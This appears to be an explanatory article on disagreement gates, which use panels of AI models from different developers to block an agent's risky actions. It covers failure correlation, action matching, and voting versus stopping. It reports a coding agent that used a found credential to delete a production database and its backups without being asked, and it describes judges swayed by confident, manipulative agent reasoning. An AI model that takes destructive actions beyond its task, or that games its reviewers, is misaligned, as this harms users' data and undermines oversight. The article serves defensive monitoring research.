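# Disagreement between independently built AI models as a trigger for blocking an agent's actions

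## What a disagreement gate is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or changing files. A disagreement gate checks an agent's next action before it runs. Software gives the same situation to models from other developers and either compares what they would do or asks them to judge the action. If the models agree, the action runs. If they differ, the gate blocks the action or escalates it, which means passing it to a person or to a check that uses more resources. The models whose answers the gate compares are its panel, and the action they are asked about is the proposed action, usually a single tool call with its arguments. The idea comes from N-version programming, which predates language models. In that method, separate teams write the same program, and comparing the outputs exposes faults. The hope in both cases is that independent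 builders make different mistakes, so that a mistake shows up as a difference.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), which proposes a check of this kind for cloud infrastructure, describes an invented but believable case. A database agent has orders to keep disk use below 80%. After a storage alert, the agent finds the volume for historical backups 95% full. It reasons correctly that old backups can be safely deleted. The volume also has a directory named `/backups/active/`, and the agent takes "active" to mean backups still in progress, when the directory actually holds the production database's only restore points. To free space, the agent proposes `rm -rf /backups/active/*`, which would delete everything in the directory without asking for confirmation. If a disk failed after that, the data could not be recovered.

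The usual defences don't stop this deletion. The command is well formed, it matches the patterns the agent is allowed to use, and the agent's account has the permissions it needs. A policy engine, which tests each request against fixed rules, can refuse deletions outside a maintenance window, but it lacks the context that makes this one a disaster. An audit log records the damage only afterwards. A person who read every command might well catch it, but He and Yu point out that people who see dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly.

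Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in one call to the cloud provider Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and the call carried valid credentials. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it chose to do so as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway recovered the data and now holds all such deletions for 48 hours before they become final. A delay like that is cheaper than a panel of models and doesn't depend on how well the models reason, but it helps only where an action can wait or someone can undo it.

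### Asking two more models

Suppose a gate gives the same alert, directory listing and instructions to two models from other developers. They might propose pruning files older than 30 days from /backups/historical/, as a sample request in He and Yu's paper does. If both propose this, their answer differs from the agent's original command, so the gate blocks the deletion and shows a person the two targets side by side. That comparison is much easier to judge than the original command alone.

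But the other two models are working from the same ambiguous directory name. If they also take "active" to mean "in progress", all three propose the same deletion, and the gate finds no difference and lets the agent delete the restore points. A difference also doesn't always indicate a problem. If the first agent had proposed to prune the historical files at 30 days and another model had preferred 60, a strict gate would have blocked a good action.

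| | The action was fine | The action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel agrees, action runs** | Agree and right: all three prune /backups/historical/ at 30 days | Miss: all three delete /backups/active/ |
| **Panel differs, gate stops it** | False alarm: the agent prunes at 30 days, another model at 60 | Catch: the agent deletes /backups/active/, the others prune /backups/historical/ |

A gate's value depends on how often the panel shares a wrong answer and how often it disagrees without good reason. He and Yu measure the corresponding errors of their own system as an unsafe approval rate, the share of unsafe changes it approves, and a false rejection rate, the share of safe changes it rejects. Neither rate means much alone, because a gate could bring the first to zero by blocking everything, or the second to zero by blocking nothing.

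### Voting, debating and stopping

Engineers also use several models at once to get better answers, and results about this use are easily mistaken for results about gates. In majority voting, each model answers separately and the system takes the most frequent answer. In debate, the models see one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds before the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two methods on seven benchmarks in *Debate or Vote*. Five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77% with a plain vote, compared with 72% for a single copy and 74% for the best version of debate. They explain this result with a mathematical model in which each agent holds weights over the possible answers and, in every round, adds to an answer's weight for each peer that gave it. Under those assumptions, peers can raise or lower an agent's belief in the right answer, but its expected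 value stays where it started (the belief is a martingale).

Majority voting suits questions that must get an answer, but it is a poor safeguard for irreversible commands. Suppose two of three models propose deleting /backups/active/ and the third proposes pruning the historical files. A majority vote would run the deletion, but a gate that requires unanimity would block it because one model disagreed.

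A rule can also fall between voting and requiring unanimity. *IRIS* (2026), about an agent system for studying phase transitions in materials, examines a rule that puts each problem to one model ten times and applies a fix only if at least *k* of the ten repeats choose it. Otherwise, the system stops and passes the case to a person. Setting *k* = 1 amounts to voting, because the system acts on the most popular fix, while at *k* = 10 a single dissent stops it. Because the repeats all come from one model, the rule measures self-consistency, and a model can repeat the same misreading ten times.

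Having models debate before a gate compares their answers is counterproductive, because debate tends to remove the differences that the gate relies on. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model through three rounds of debate on hard mathematics and science questions. The copies adopted the majority's answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Often at least one copy had the correct answer but the final vote lost it. The share of questions that at least one copy had right was as much as 32.3 percentage points higher than the share that the vote got right.

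Debate can lead even models from different developers to agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated 4,158 multiple-choice questions. The three models disagreed on 1,963 of them before the debate, and by the final round they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of those (23.9%).

Their counts also allow a rough comparison between debating and stopping when the models disagree. After the debate, the models agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them, or 14.6%. A gate placed before the debate would have let through only the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start. That group accounts for 117 of the 586 wrong answers, an error rate of about 5%. But the gate would have stopped 47% of all questions, and the debate brought more than two thirds of those to a unanimous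 right answer. Debate therefore looks better for an exam. Stopping looks better for deleting backups, because a person can review a stopped command an hour later but can't recover a deleted restore point.

### Independence and correlation

Two models fail independently if an error by one tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong too. Say each is wrong on 10 inputs in 100. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on about 1 in 100. If they always fail on the same inputs, both are wrong on 10 in 100 and the second model adds nothing. Failure correlation places a pair of models on this scale. Score each model 1 where it is wrong and 0 where it is right; the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores, which is the definition He and Yu use, comes to

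ρ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. Independence gives 0. Two equally accurate models that always fail together give 1. With both failure rates at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 means that both are wrong on 5.5 inputs in 100, more than five times the independent figure.

The gate misses a joint failure only when every model on the panel proposes the same wrong action. If one model would delete /backups/active/ and another would drop a customer table, both are badly wrong, but the gate still stops the action because they disagree. Panels that only approve or reject lose this protection, since two wrong approvals of a harmful command always match.

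He and Yu trace correlated failures to common training data, similar architectures, prompts and biases. The clearest case is a panel made up of one model under several prompts. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) builds such a panel for content moderation, with each copy prompted to weigh different considerations, and uses the copies' disagreement to decide which posts need further review. The paper warns that the copies may still share blind spots. It treats their disagreement as evidence that a decision is sensitive to perspective, which is a weaker claim than that someone has made an error.

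Separate models can also err in the same direction. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels human raters had settled on. Before the raters discussed their differences, they had agreed with each other less than the models did, so part of the gap may come from the task. Still, the models' errors ran in the same direction, and anyone who looked only at their agreement would have overestimated the quality of their labels.

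Agreement still provides some evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled 265,000 answers to science and competition mathematics questions and found that the two were weakly related, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, which was overconfident but no more accurate.

### Differing over nothing

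Some disagreement is noise. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model acting as judge in a database migration task changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. A gate that compared this judge's repeated verdicts would have raised an alarm on about one item in six.

Differences between models can be larger. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that any two top-tier models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Different answers to an exam question mean that at least one of the models is wrong, but two agents can choose different actions that are both sound, because there are many good ways to do a task such as freeing disk space.

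Models also differ in how readily they act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) separates the ability to tell when an agent should hold back from the general tendency to go ahead. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were nearly equal in ability (1.78 and 1.73 on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart), but GPT-5.5 had a clear bias towards acting and Opus 4.7 had almost none. *DelegationBench* (2026) found a similar spread among ten models. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which they went ahead by between 16.7 and 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Two models that differ in this way may both understand the directory name on the backup volume, yet one may prune the old files while the other asks first. The gate would count that as disagreement, even though neither model has made a mistake about the backups.

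Models can also judge identical evidence differently. In *Taxi* (2026), which analyses agents that assess security findings, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order. One called an unrestricted database volume a vulnerability, and the other called it a false positive. A person who receives that case learns that it is contestable but has to work out alone which model is right.

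Because disagreement comes in degrees, researchers often score how far the models differ on each case and test how well that score separates errors from correct cases. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran one model's answers through a second model and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

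The gap exists because a model that is wrong but certain shows no uncertainty to measure, so an agent with a confident but mistaken reading of "active" gives no warning. The experiment used small open models, of at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.73, the correct answer looks more suspicious than the wrong one in about a quarter of the pairs that match one with the other. AUROC also summarizes a signal across every possible alarm threshold, whereas a gate has to use a single threshold.

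## Deciding whether two proposed actions differ

Before a gate can block an action, software has to decide whether two proposals differ. This is harder for actions than for exam answers, because two models can write different commands that do the same thing, or nearly identical commands that have very different results.

To compare proposed actions, software first gives every model the user's instruction, the history of the task, the results of earlier tool calls and the list of available tools. The wording of the request can also affect whether a model chooses to act. *DelegationBench* put the same decisions to ten models in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points between formats, compared with only 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

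Each model then returns an answer, preferably in fixed fields. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, Hachalli Karanam and Kennady (2025) had models from OpenAI, Google and xAI test websites together. Each model received a screenshot and returned an action type, a target, any text to enter, a confidence score and a short reason. The only five action types were open an address, click, fill in a field, scroll and report.

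Next, software puts the answers into a common form, for example by sorting the arguments, filling in default values and turning relative file paths into full ones. Finally, it applies a rule to decide whether the actions match or differ. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) scores a pair of actions 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Two calls to the same tool count as a contradiction if their arguments lead to different outcomes. A gate has to treat an unclear pair as either a match or a difference, and treating it as a difference is safer when the command is irreversible.

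The rule also has to cover cases where a model asks the user a question instead of acting, or produces output the software can't read. *DiscernBench* (2026) tried a majority vote among three specialist models, which left unreadable outputs and three-way splits unresolved. A gate would escalate both kinds of case.

### Separate proposals or a shared one

In one design, each model proposes an action without seeing the others' proposals. The website testers began this way, but then read one another's proposals and changed about 20% of them before voting. A gate would compare the proposals before the models read one another's.

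In the other design, the panel reviews a single proposal. He and Yu's check for cloud infrastructure works like this. Reviewers receive the resources that the agent wants to change, the exact operations, and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. They also receive the agent's observations, its tool results and a summary of its reasoning. Each reviewer works in a sandbox with a read-only snapshot of the system and returns an approval or a rejection with a reason. The change can go ahead only if

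Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ,

where the sum runs over the reviewers who approve, wᵢ is a reviewer's authority in the field, cᵢ is a confidence score based largely on its past reliability, and the threshold τ rises with the risk. A confident rejection from a critical role, such as a security auditor, can veto the change, but an ordinary rejection doesn't always stop it.

Review takes less work because each model only judges an action and the software only compares verdicts. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that if the models write their own proposals, the system needs further rules for grouping them, putting them into a common form and tying them to the evidence. The drawback of review is that the panel reads the proposer's account, which in the backup example would include the mistaken belief that "active" means backups still in progress.

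Experiments on AI judges suggest that such an account can sway a reviewer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came alone, 29.7% of those with a plain justification and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning. Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3% without an explanation to about 12% with one. The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers, and didn't clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hiding the proposer's reasoning from a panel would therefore probably lead it to block more bad actions, but also more good ones.

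A second test by Cai and colleagues gives a better argument for separate proposals. The judges answered 70 easy questions correctly 93.2% of the time. When they were shown a deliberately wrong answer to the same questions, they rejected it 84% of the time, or 77% when it came with a persuasive explanation. Comparing the judges' own answers with the proposed ones would have exposed at least 93% of the errors, because a correct answer always differs from a wrong one. However, the questions were easy by design, and short answers are much simpler to match than commands.

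Letting reviewers investigate for themselves doesn't remove the problem. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, then added a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. On four of the five datasets, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work, so a proposer's favourable account may sway reviewers less than the 40% suggests. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning not to defer cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%.

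Framing can sway a model's judgment without any false statement about the verdict. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two browser agents succeeded about equally often, but judges overestimated the one that wrote confident, manipulative reasoning by about 20 percentage points. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that models missed more security flaws when the prompt stressed the benefits of marking code safe.

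One result favours review, however. All ten models in *DelegationBench* asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of judgments but only 4.2% of tasks. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, models that each propose an action might all go ahead with a deletion they would have questioned as reviewers.

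A compromise is to have each reviewer work out its own answer before judging the proposal. Cai and colleagues tried this with ten judges facing persuasive explanations. It raised the judges' rejection of wrong answers by an average of 13% compared with seeing the explanations alone, though the effect varied by judge.

### Four levels of comparison

The gate can compare the text of two commands, the tool calls behind them, their effects or the panel's verdicts.

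| What the gate compares | Two outputs that count as the same | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | `rm -rf /backups/historical/2024`, written identically twice | Any difference in spelling or spacing raises an alarm |
| Normalized tool call | `delete(path="/backups/historical/2024", force=true)` and the same call with its arguments in reverse order | Different tools that do the same job don't match |
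| Predicted effect | `rm -rf /backups/historical/2024` and `find /backups/historical/2024 -delete` | The prediction may be wrong or leave out an effect that matters |
| Verdict | Two approvals of `rm -rf /backups/active/*` | Models can approve for incompatible reasons |

The two commands in the third row both remove the 2024 directory and its contents. They share little text beyond the path, and normalizing the arguments doesn't help, because an agent usually passes a shell command to its tool as a single string. Software that lists the files each command would remove gets the same list for both, so it lets the action run.

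Two proposed actions can look almost identical but have different effects, as in an example from *DelegationBench*. A user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. One model proposes `remove_file(path="Downloads/preview.png", mode="trash")`, and another proposes the same call with the mode set to permanent deletion. Only the first call lets the user restore the file, which stays in the trash for 30 days. A rule that accepted 90% text similarity might let the second call through. Comparing effects would also miss the difference if it only checked whether the file was gone from the folder.

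Under He and Yu's definition, two actions are equivalent if they have the same "application-relevant outcome" in a given situation. This definition covers both cases, but only after someone decides which outcomes are relevant. For deletions, the relevant outcomes have to include whether a copy survives.

Software can predict some effects by running the actions on a copy of the system. In a retail test, *DelegationBench* ran tool calls on copies of the customer and order records, then compared the results with the intended state, including refunds and changes of address. This works well for databases that are easy to copy, but not for an email or a payment to an outside company.

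Verdicts are the easiest outputs to compare but carry the least information. One reviewer might approve the deletion of /backups/active/ because it assumes the files are unfinished backups, and another because it assumes copies exist elsewhere. A gate that compares only verdicts would count this as agreement. Written reasons are difficult to compare. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that honest agents' free-text reasons varied so widely that a filter based on similarity of meaning could not reliably pick out corrupted ones. A tighter output format cut the variation twenty-fold. A gate could therefore require reviewers to fill in fields, such as what the directory contains and where another copy is, and compare those.

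### What exact matching gets wrong

An audit in *DelegationBench* (October 2026) shows how much the matching rule affects whether two actions count as the same. Ten models worked on 48 tasks in a sandbox with 15 simulated tools, without seeing the action the benchmark's author intended for each task. In 29 of the tasks, the text determined every argument, so software could test whether a call matched the intended one exactly. The models called the intended tool 1,011 times on those tasks. An exact-match rule accepted 600 of the calls (59.3%), while a matcher that first standardized spacing, values and date formats accepted 900 (89.0%).

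Two members of the author's lab then checked a sample of 200 calls, 100 that the exact rule had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. Of these, 160 came from the main tasks and 40 from a follow-up in which the models had asked for permission and received it. Each reviewer labelled every call without seeing which model had made it, whether the rule had accepted it or how the other reviewer had labelled it. They agreed on 194 of the 200. Both judged all 100 accepted calls equivalent to the intended action. One also judged 88 of the rejected calls equivalent, and the other 92. With the sample weighted to represent all the calls, the estimated share of equivalent calls on the main tasks was 93.9% by one reviewer's labels and 96.0% by the other's.

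Counting the follow-up, the exact rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls. An automated sorting attributed most of these rejections, 357, to format alone. Another 59 calls had a changed value, 38 did something narrower or safer than intended, 17 had a changed target and 6 lacked an argument. Both people judged all six of the narrower calls in their sample to be different from the intended action and safer, so a gate that checks only for differences would stop those calls too. The two people disagreed about rewritten profile texts and about calendar entries with redundant or conflicting times, where no simple rule settles what counts as the same.

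Comparing only the names of the tools would instead have missed almost every real difference between calls, because those differences lay in the arguments. Just 5 of the 1,435 valid runs on these tasks called a tool other than the intended one. In about 30% of the runs the model didn't call the intended tool, nearly always because it called none. A gate would therefore need a rule for cases where one model calls a tool and another doesn't.

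These figures don't measure a gate's false alarm rate, because the audit compared each call with one fixed reference, while a gate compares calls from two models that may each use their own format. The normalized matcher also came after the audit, so it may perform worse on new calls. Still, the two rules differed by 30 points on the same calls, which is enough to make exact matching a poor choice for most tools.

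### Why long tasks are harder to compare

A long task can usually be done well in several ways. To free disk space, an agent could delete old backups, compress them or move them to cheaper storage, and it could check the retention policy before or after it measures the files. Even the same agent varies between runs. Yagubyan (2026) found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* that repeated runs tend to use the same tools with different arguments. In one test in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet repeated its decision in 82% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 44%.

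Even occasional harmless differences make a false alarm likely over a long task. If two sound agents choose different but acceptable actions at one step in ten, and the steps are independent, a 20-step task has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing without a false alarm.

An early difference also changes what comes after it. Abichandani and colleagues measure this for two runs of one agent from the same starting point. They score each pair of actions 0, 0.5 or 1, as described above, and add up the scores with later steps counting for less:

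D = Σ γᵗdₜ,

where dₜ is the score at step t and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a contradiction at the first step followed by complete agreement gives a total of 1. If the first difference sends the runs down separate paths and they contradict each other at every step, the total approaches 10.

The method pairs actions by step number, so a gate can register a disagreement between models that propose the same change. Suppose one model lists a directory and then prunes it, while another reads a README file before doing the same. The first step pairs a listing with a reading, and the second pairs a deletion with a listing. Neither pair matches, even though the models differ only by one extra lookup.

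That lookup may also have given the second model better information. If the README explains that /backups/active/ holds the only restore points, the models will disagree because they have different information, even if they reason equally well. He and Yu avoid this by requiring all reviewers to judge the same package of evidence and to reject or abstain if the packages don't match.

A gate that collects separate proposals can do something similar by replaying the first agent's history to the other models before each comparison, which keeps their choices aligned. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 received the histories behind 240 choices that Gemini 2.0 Flash had made in a coordination game. They made the same choice as Gemini 94.2% and 95.4% of the time, respectively, compared with 10% expected by chance. But the other models then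 see only what the first agent looked up. If it never opened the README, the directory's purpose is missing from every model's context. If each model investigates separately, one of them may find the missing fact, but there will be more false alarms.

### Every step, irreversible steps or the end state

Comparing the models' proposed actions at every step gives the earliest warning, but most steps in a long task only read or list things, and differences at those steps rarely matter.

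A gate can instead wait for actions that are hard to undo. He and Yu give each proposed change a risk score that could serve this purpose. The base score is the largest of three numbers: the share of the system affected multiplied by the privileges required, the irreversibility of the change, and the sensitivity of the data. The operator can scale down the last two. Deleting files or dropping a database scores 1 for irreversibility, and a harmless change of settings scores 0. Thin or outdated evidence then raises the result:

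R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU),

where U is the uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and η is a weight that the operator chooses. A base score of 0.4 with ηU = 0.5 becomes 0.7. In their system a higher score calls for stronger approval, but a gate could also use it to decide which steps to compare at all.

The weak point is an action that only looks reversible. For example, an agent might set the retention period for backups to zero days, which only changes a setting until a scheduled job deletes the backups that night.

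Comparing end states allows two agents to work in different orders, as long as they leave the system in the same condition. However, it can hide faults along the way. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), GPT-6 Sol rejected some customer service conversations that the benchmark had scored as successful from their results. In one, the agent had made all three requested database changes correctly but had sent messages and tool calls in the same turn, which the policy forbade. Ignoring that fault may be reasonable, but it would be less reasonable to ignore an agent skipping the customer's confirmation, even though the database might end up the same.

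The end state also has to come from the system itself, not from the agent's report. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 units of migrated database code against a real Oracle database and could confirm only 108 as correct, fewer than had been reported as successful.

Comparing end states after a deletion is too late unless the agents work on a copy. On the backup volume, a gate could let every model list and read files, and compare proposals only when one would delete something or change a retention setting. It would then compare which files each proposal would remove, when it would remove them, and whether another copy of each file would remain.

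## How often a shared mistake gets through

Once software can tell whether two proposals match, a two-model gate's miss rate depends on how often each model is wrong, how strongly their failures are correlated, and how often two wrong proposals match. Rearranging the definition of failure correlation gives the chance that both models are wrong on the same input:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

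The first term is the rate under independence, and the second is the excess that correlation adds. If s is the chance that the two wrong actions match when both models are wrong, then

miss rate = s · P(both wrong).

Suppose each model proposes a wrong action on 5% of inputs. With ρ = 0, both are wrong on 0.25% of inputs. With ρ = 0.5, the figure is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. If s = 0.6, the gate misses wrong actions on about 1.6% of inputs, nearly a third of the first model's errors. With ρ = 0 and the same s, it would miss only 3% of those errors.

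More accurate models make fewer errors, but the gate doesn't necessarily catch a larger share of them. When both models have the same error rate p, the share it misses is s(p + ρ(1 − p)), which approaches sρ as p shrinks. Cutting both error rates from 5% to 1%, with ρ and s unchanged, lowers the miss rate from 1.6% to 0.3% of actions, but the gate still misses 30% of the agent's errors. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, measures dependence as the ratio of actual joint failures to the number that independence predicts. The same improvement raises that ratio from 10.5 to 50.5, which makes the pair look far worse even though fewer errors get through.

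A second model that is much more accurate than the agent firmly limits shared mistakes, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. If the agent errs on 5% of actions and the second model on 1%, the gate lets a shared mistake through on at most 1% of actions. In that worst case, the agent shares every one of the second model's mistakes, yet the correlation ρ between their errors is only 0.44. A modest ρ can therefore hide complete overlap when the error rates differ.

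The value of s depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong about an image, they gave the same wrong answer 64% to 74% of the time. Shuffling the pairing of answers across questions cut that to 26% or 27%, so having few options to choose from explains only part of the agreement.

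An agent's possible mistakes are more varied than the options in an exam, which should lower s. The value of s also depends on what the gate compares. It is 1 if the gate compares approvals, and lower if the gate compares exact text, because the gate then stops two equally bad deletions that are written differently.

### Stopping or voting

With a third model, a system can take a vote instead of stopping at every difference. Suppose three models are each wrong 5% of the time, with ρ = 0.5 for every pair and a 60% chance that any two wrong actions match. Comparing the two rules also requires an assumption about how often all three fail together. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides a suitable statistical model, in which each input has a random difficulty that sets every AI model's chance of error. An AI model that errs gives one common wrong answer with a fixed probability, and otherwise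 an answer that no other model gives. That probability must be about 77% here, so that when two models are both wrong, they both give the common answer about 60% of the time (0.77²).

If right actions always match, 10,000 actions divide as follows.

| What the three models propose | Actions | Majority vote | Stop on any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 9,108 | Runs the right action | Runs the right action |
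| One wrong | 463 | Runs the right action | Stops |
| Two wrong, matching | 150 | Runs the wrong action | Stops |
| Two wrong, not matching | 100 | Stops | Stops |
| Three wrong, all matching | 83 | Runs the wrong action | Runs the wrong action |
| Three wrong, two matching | 73 | Runs the wrong action | Stops |
| Three wrong, none matching | 23 | Stops | Stops |

One model alone would run 500 wrong actions. The vote would run 306 wrong actions and stop 123 times, while the gate would run 83 and stop 809 times. In nearly half of the gate's stops, the agent's own action was right and another model was wrong. Harmless differences between sound actions would cause more stops.

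On these assumptions, even two models that stop when they differ let through fewer errors (about 158) than three that vote. Bishop makes a similar comparison for conventional software. If each program independently has a 90% chance of being free of faults, a pair that shuts down on any difference is unsafe only when both programs are faulty, which has a 1% chance. Three programs that vote can fail when at least two are faulty, which has a 2.8% chance.

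Voting can also hide faults during testing. Bishop describes a project on nuclear reactor protection in which engineers investigated every discrepancy among three programs and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments, which counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. The programs differed too, so the majority rule probably explains only part of the difference in detection rates.

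Liu's tests of four models from different developers show the same trade-off on real questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the models agreed unanimously on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Requiring only three of the four to agree raised coverage to 94% and lowered accuracy to 98.5%. Wrong answers accepted by agreement rose from about 0.4% to 1.4% of all problems.

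Unanimity was much less reliable on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions, or 3%. Because the models rarely all agreed, those 6 errors were enough to lower the accuracy of unanimous answers to 76.9%. A person deciding whether to trust an agreed action therefore needs to know the error rate among agreed actions as well as the miss rate.

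### Why more models help less than expected

If the models' errors were independent, each added model would multiply the joint failure rate by its own error rate, so three models that each err 5% of the time would all be wrong on about one input in 8,000. Shared causes of error prevent this. Suppose each model has error rate p, and a fraction β of its errors, such as reading "active" as "in progress", is common to every model that could join the panel and takes the same form in each. Then the miss rate can't fall below βp however large the panel is, which is 1% of all actions when p = 5% and β = 0.2.

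Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't reveal this kind of shared failure in a panel of three or more models. The table below applies the result to models that each err 5% of the time and shows how often all of them are wrong. Every pair of models in the last two columns has a correlation of 0.19.

| Models | Independent failures | Failures linked by varying difficulty | One error in five common to all |
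|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.41% | 1.01% |
| 5 | Below 0.001% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| 10 | Below 0.001% | 0.01% | 1.00% |

Testing only pairs of models would not show which of the last two columns is correct, even though their joint failure rates for ten models differ about a hundredfold. If the last column is correct, the second model provides nearly all of the reduction in joint failures, and the other eight add little except cost and false alarms.

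He and Yu suggest handling this uncertainty cautiously by assuming the worst joint distribution that fits the known error rates and pairwise correlations. They leave the calculation to future work, but it is simple when every model has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. In the worst case for the panels in the table, all the models fail whenever any two do. The bound for ten models is then 1.16%, the same as for two, so pairwise data alone are not enough to show that the extra models help.

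Real models fall between these extremes. Chen gave 330 MATH-500 problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3%. With a simpler statistical model based on the average correlation, there was no gap between the observed and predicted rates for pairs, but a gap appeared and grew as the pool got larger. It should therefore matter less for a gate with three models than for one with thirty. The observed rate is also based on only 17 failures, and Chen's 95% interval for it runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

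### The effective number of models

Researchers often summarize a correlated panel by its effective number of members,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n models make errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average error has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average error of n_eff independent models would have variance σ²/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies directly to raw average errors only if the models' error variances are equal.

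Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

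The effective number of independent judges is useful when a researcher averages many scores. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. By the formula, they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Treating their 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

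The effective number of independent models doesn't give a gate's miss rate, because a miss depends on every model being wrong at once, not on how much their average varies. In Kohli's experiment, the average error rate was 32.5%. If the nine models had behaved like 2.18 independent ones, all of them would have been wrong on 0.325^2.18, or 8.6%, of items. They were all wrong on 5.1%, and a gate would have missed only the 2.9% on which they also chose the same wrong label.

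The calculation can also underestimate the joint failure rate. The ten-model panels in the table above have an effective number of 3.7, which would suggest a rate of about 0.002%. The actual rate is 0.01% for one panel and 1% for the other.

In Kohli's data, the nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

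### A guarantee that doesn't need independence

If at least one panel member is right on each input, a unanimous action is never wrong, because it matches that member's action. This holds however strongly the other models' errors are correlated, and even if an attacker chooses the inputs, as long as one model is still right. It also holds when several actions are acceptable, provided that the comparison rule never matches an acceptable action with an unacceptable one. A rule that treated moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently as the same action would break the guarantee.

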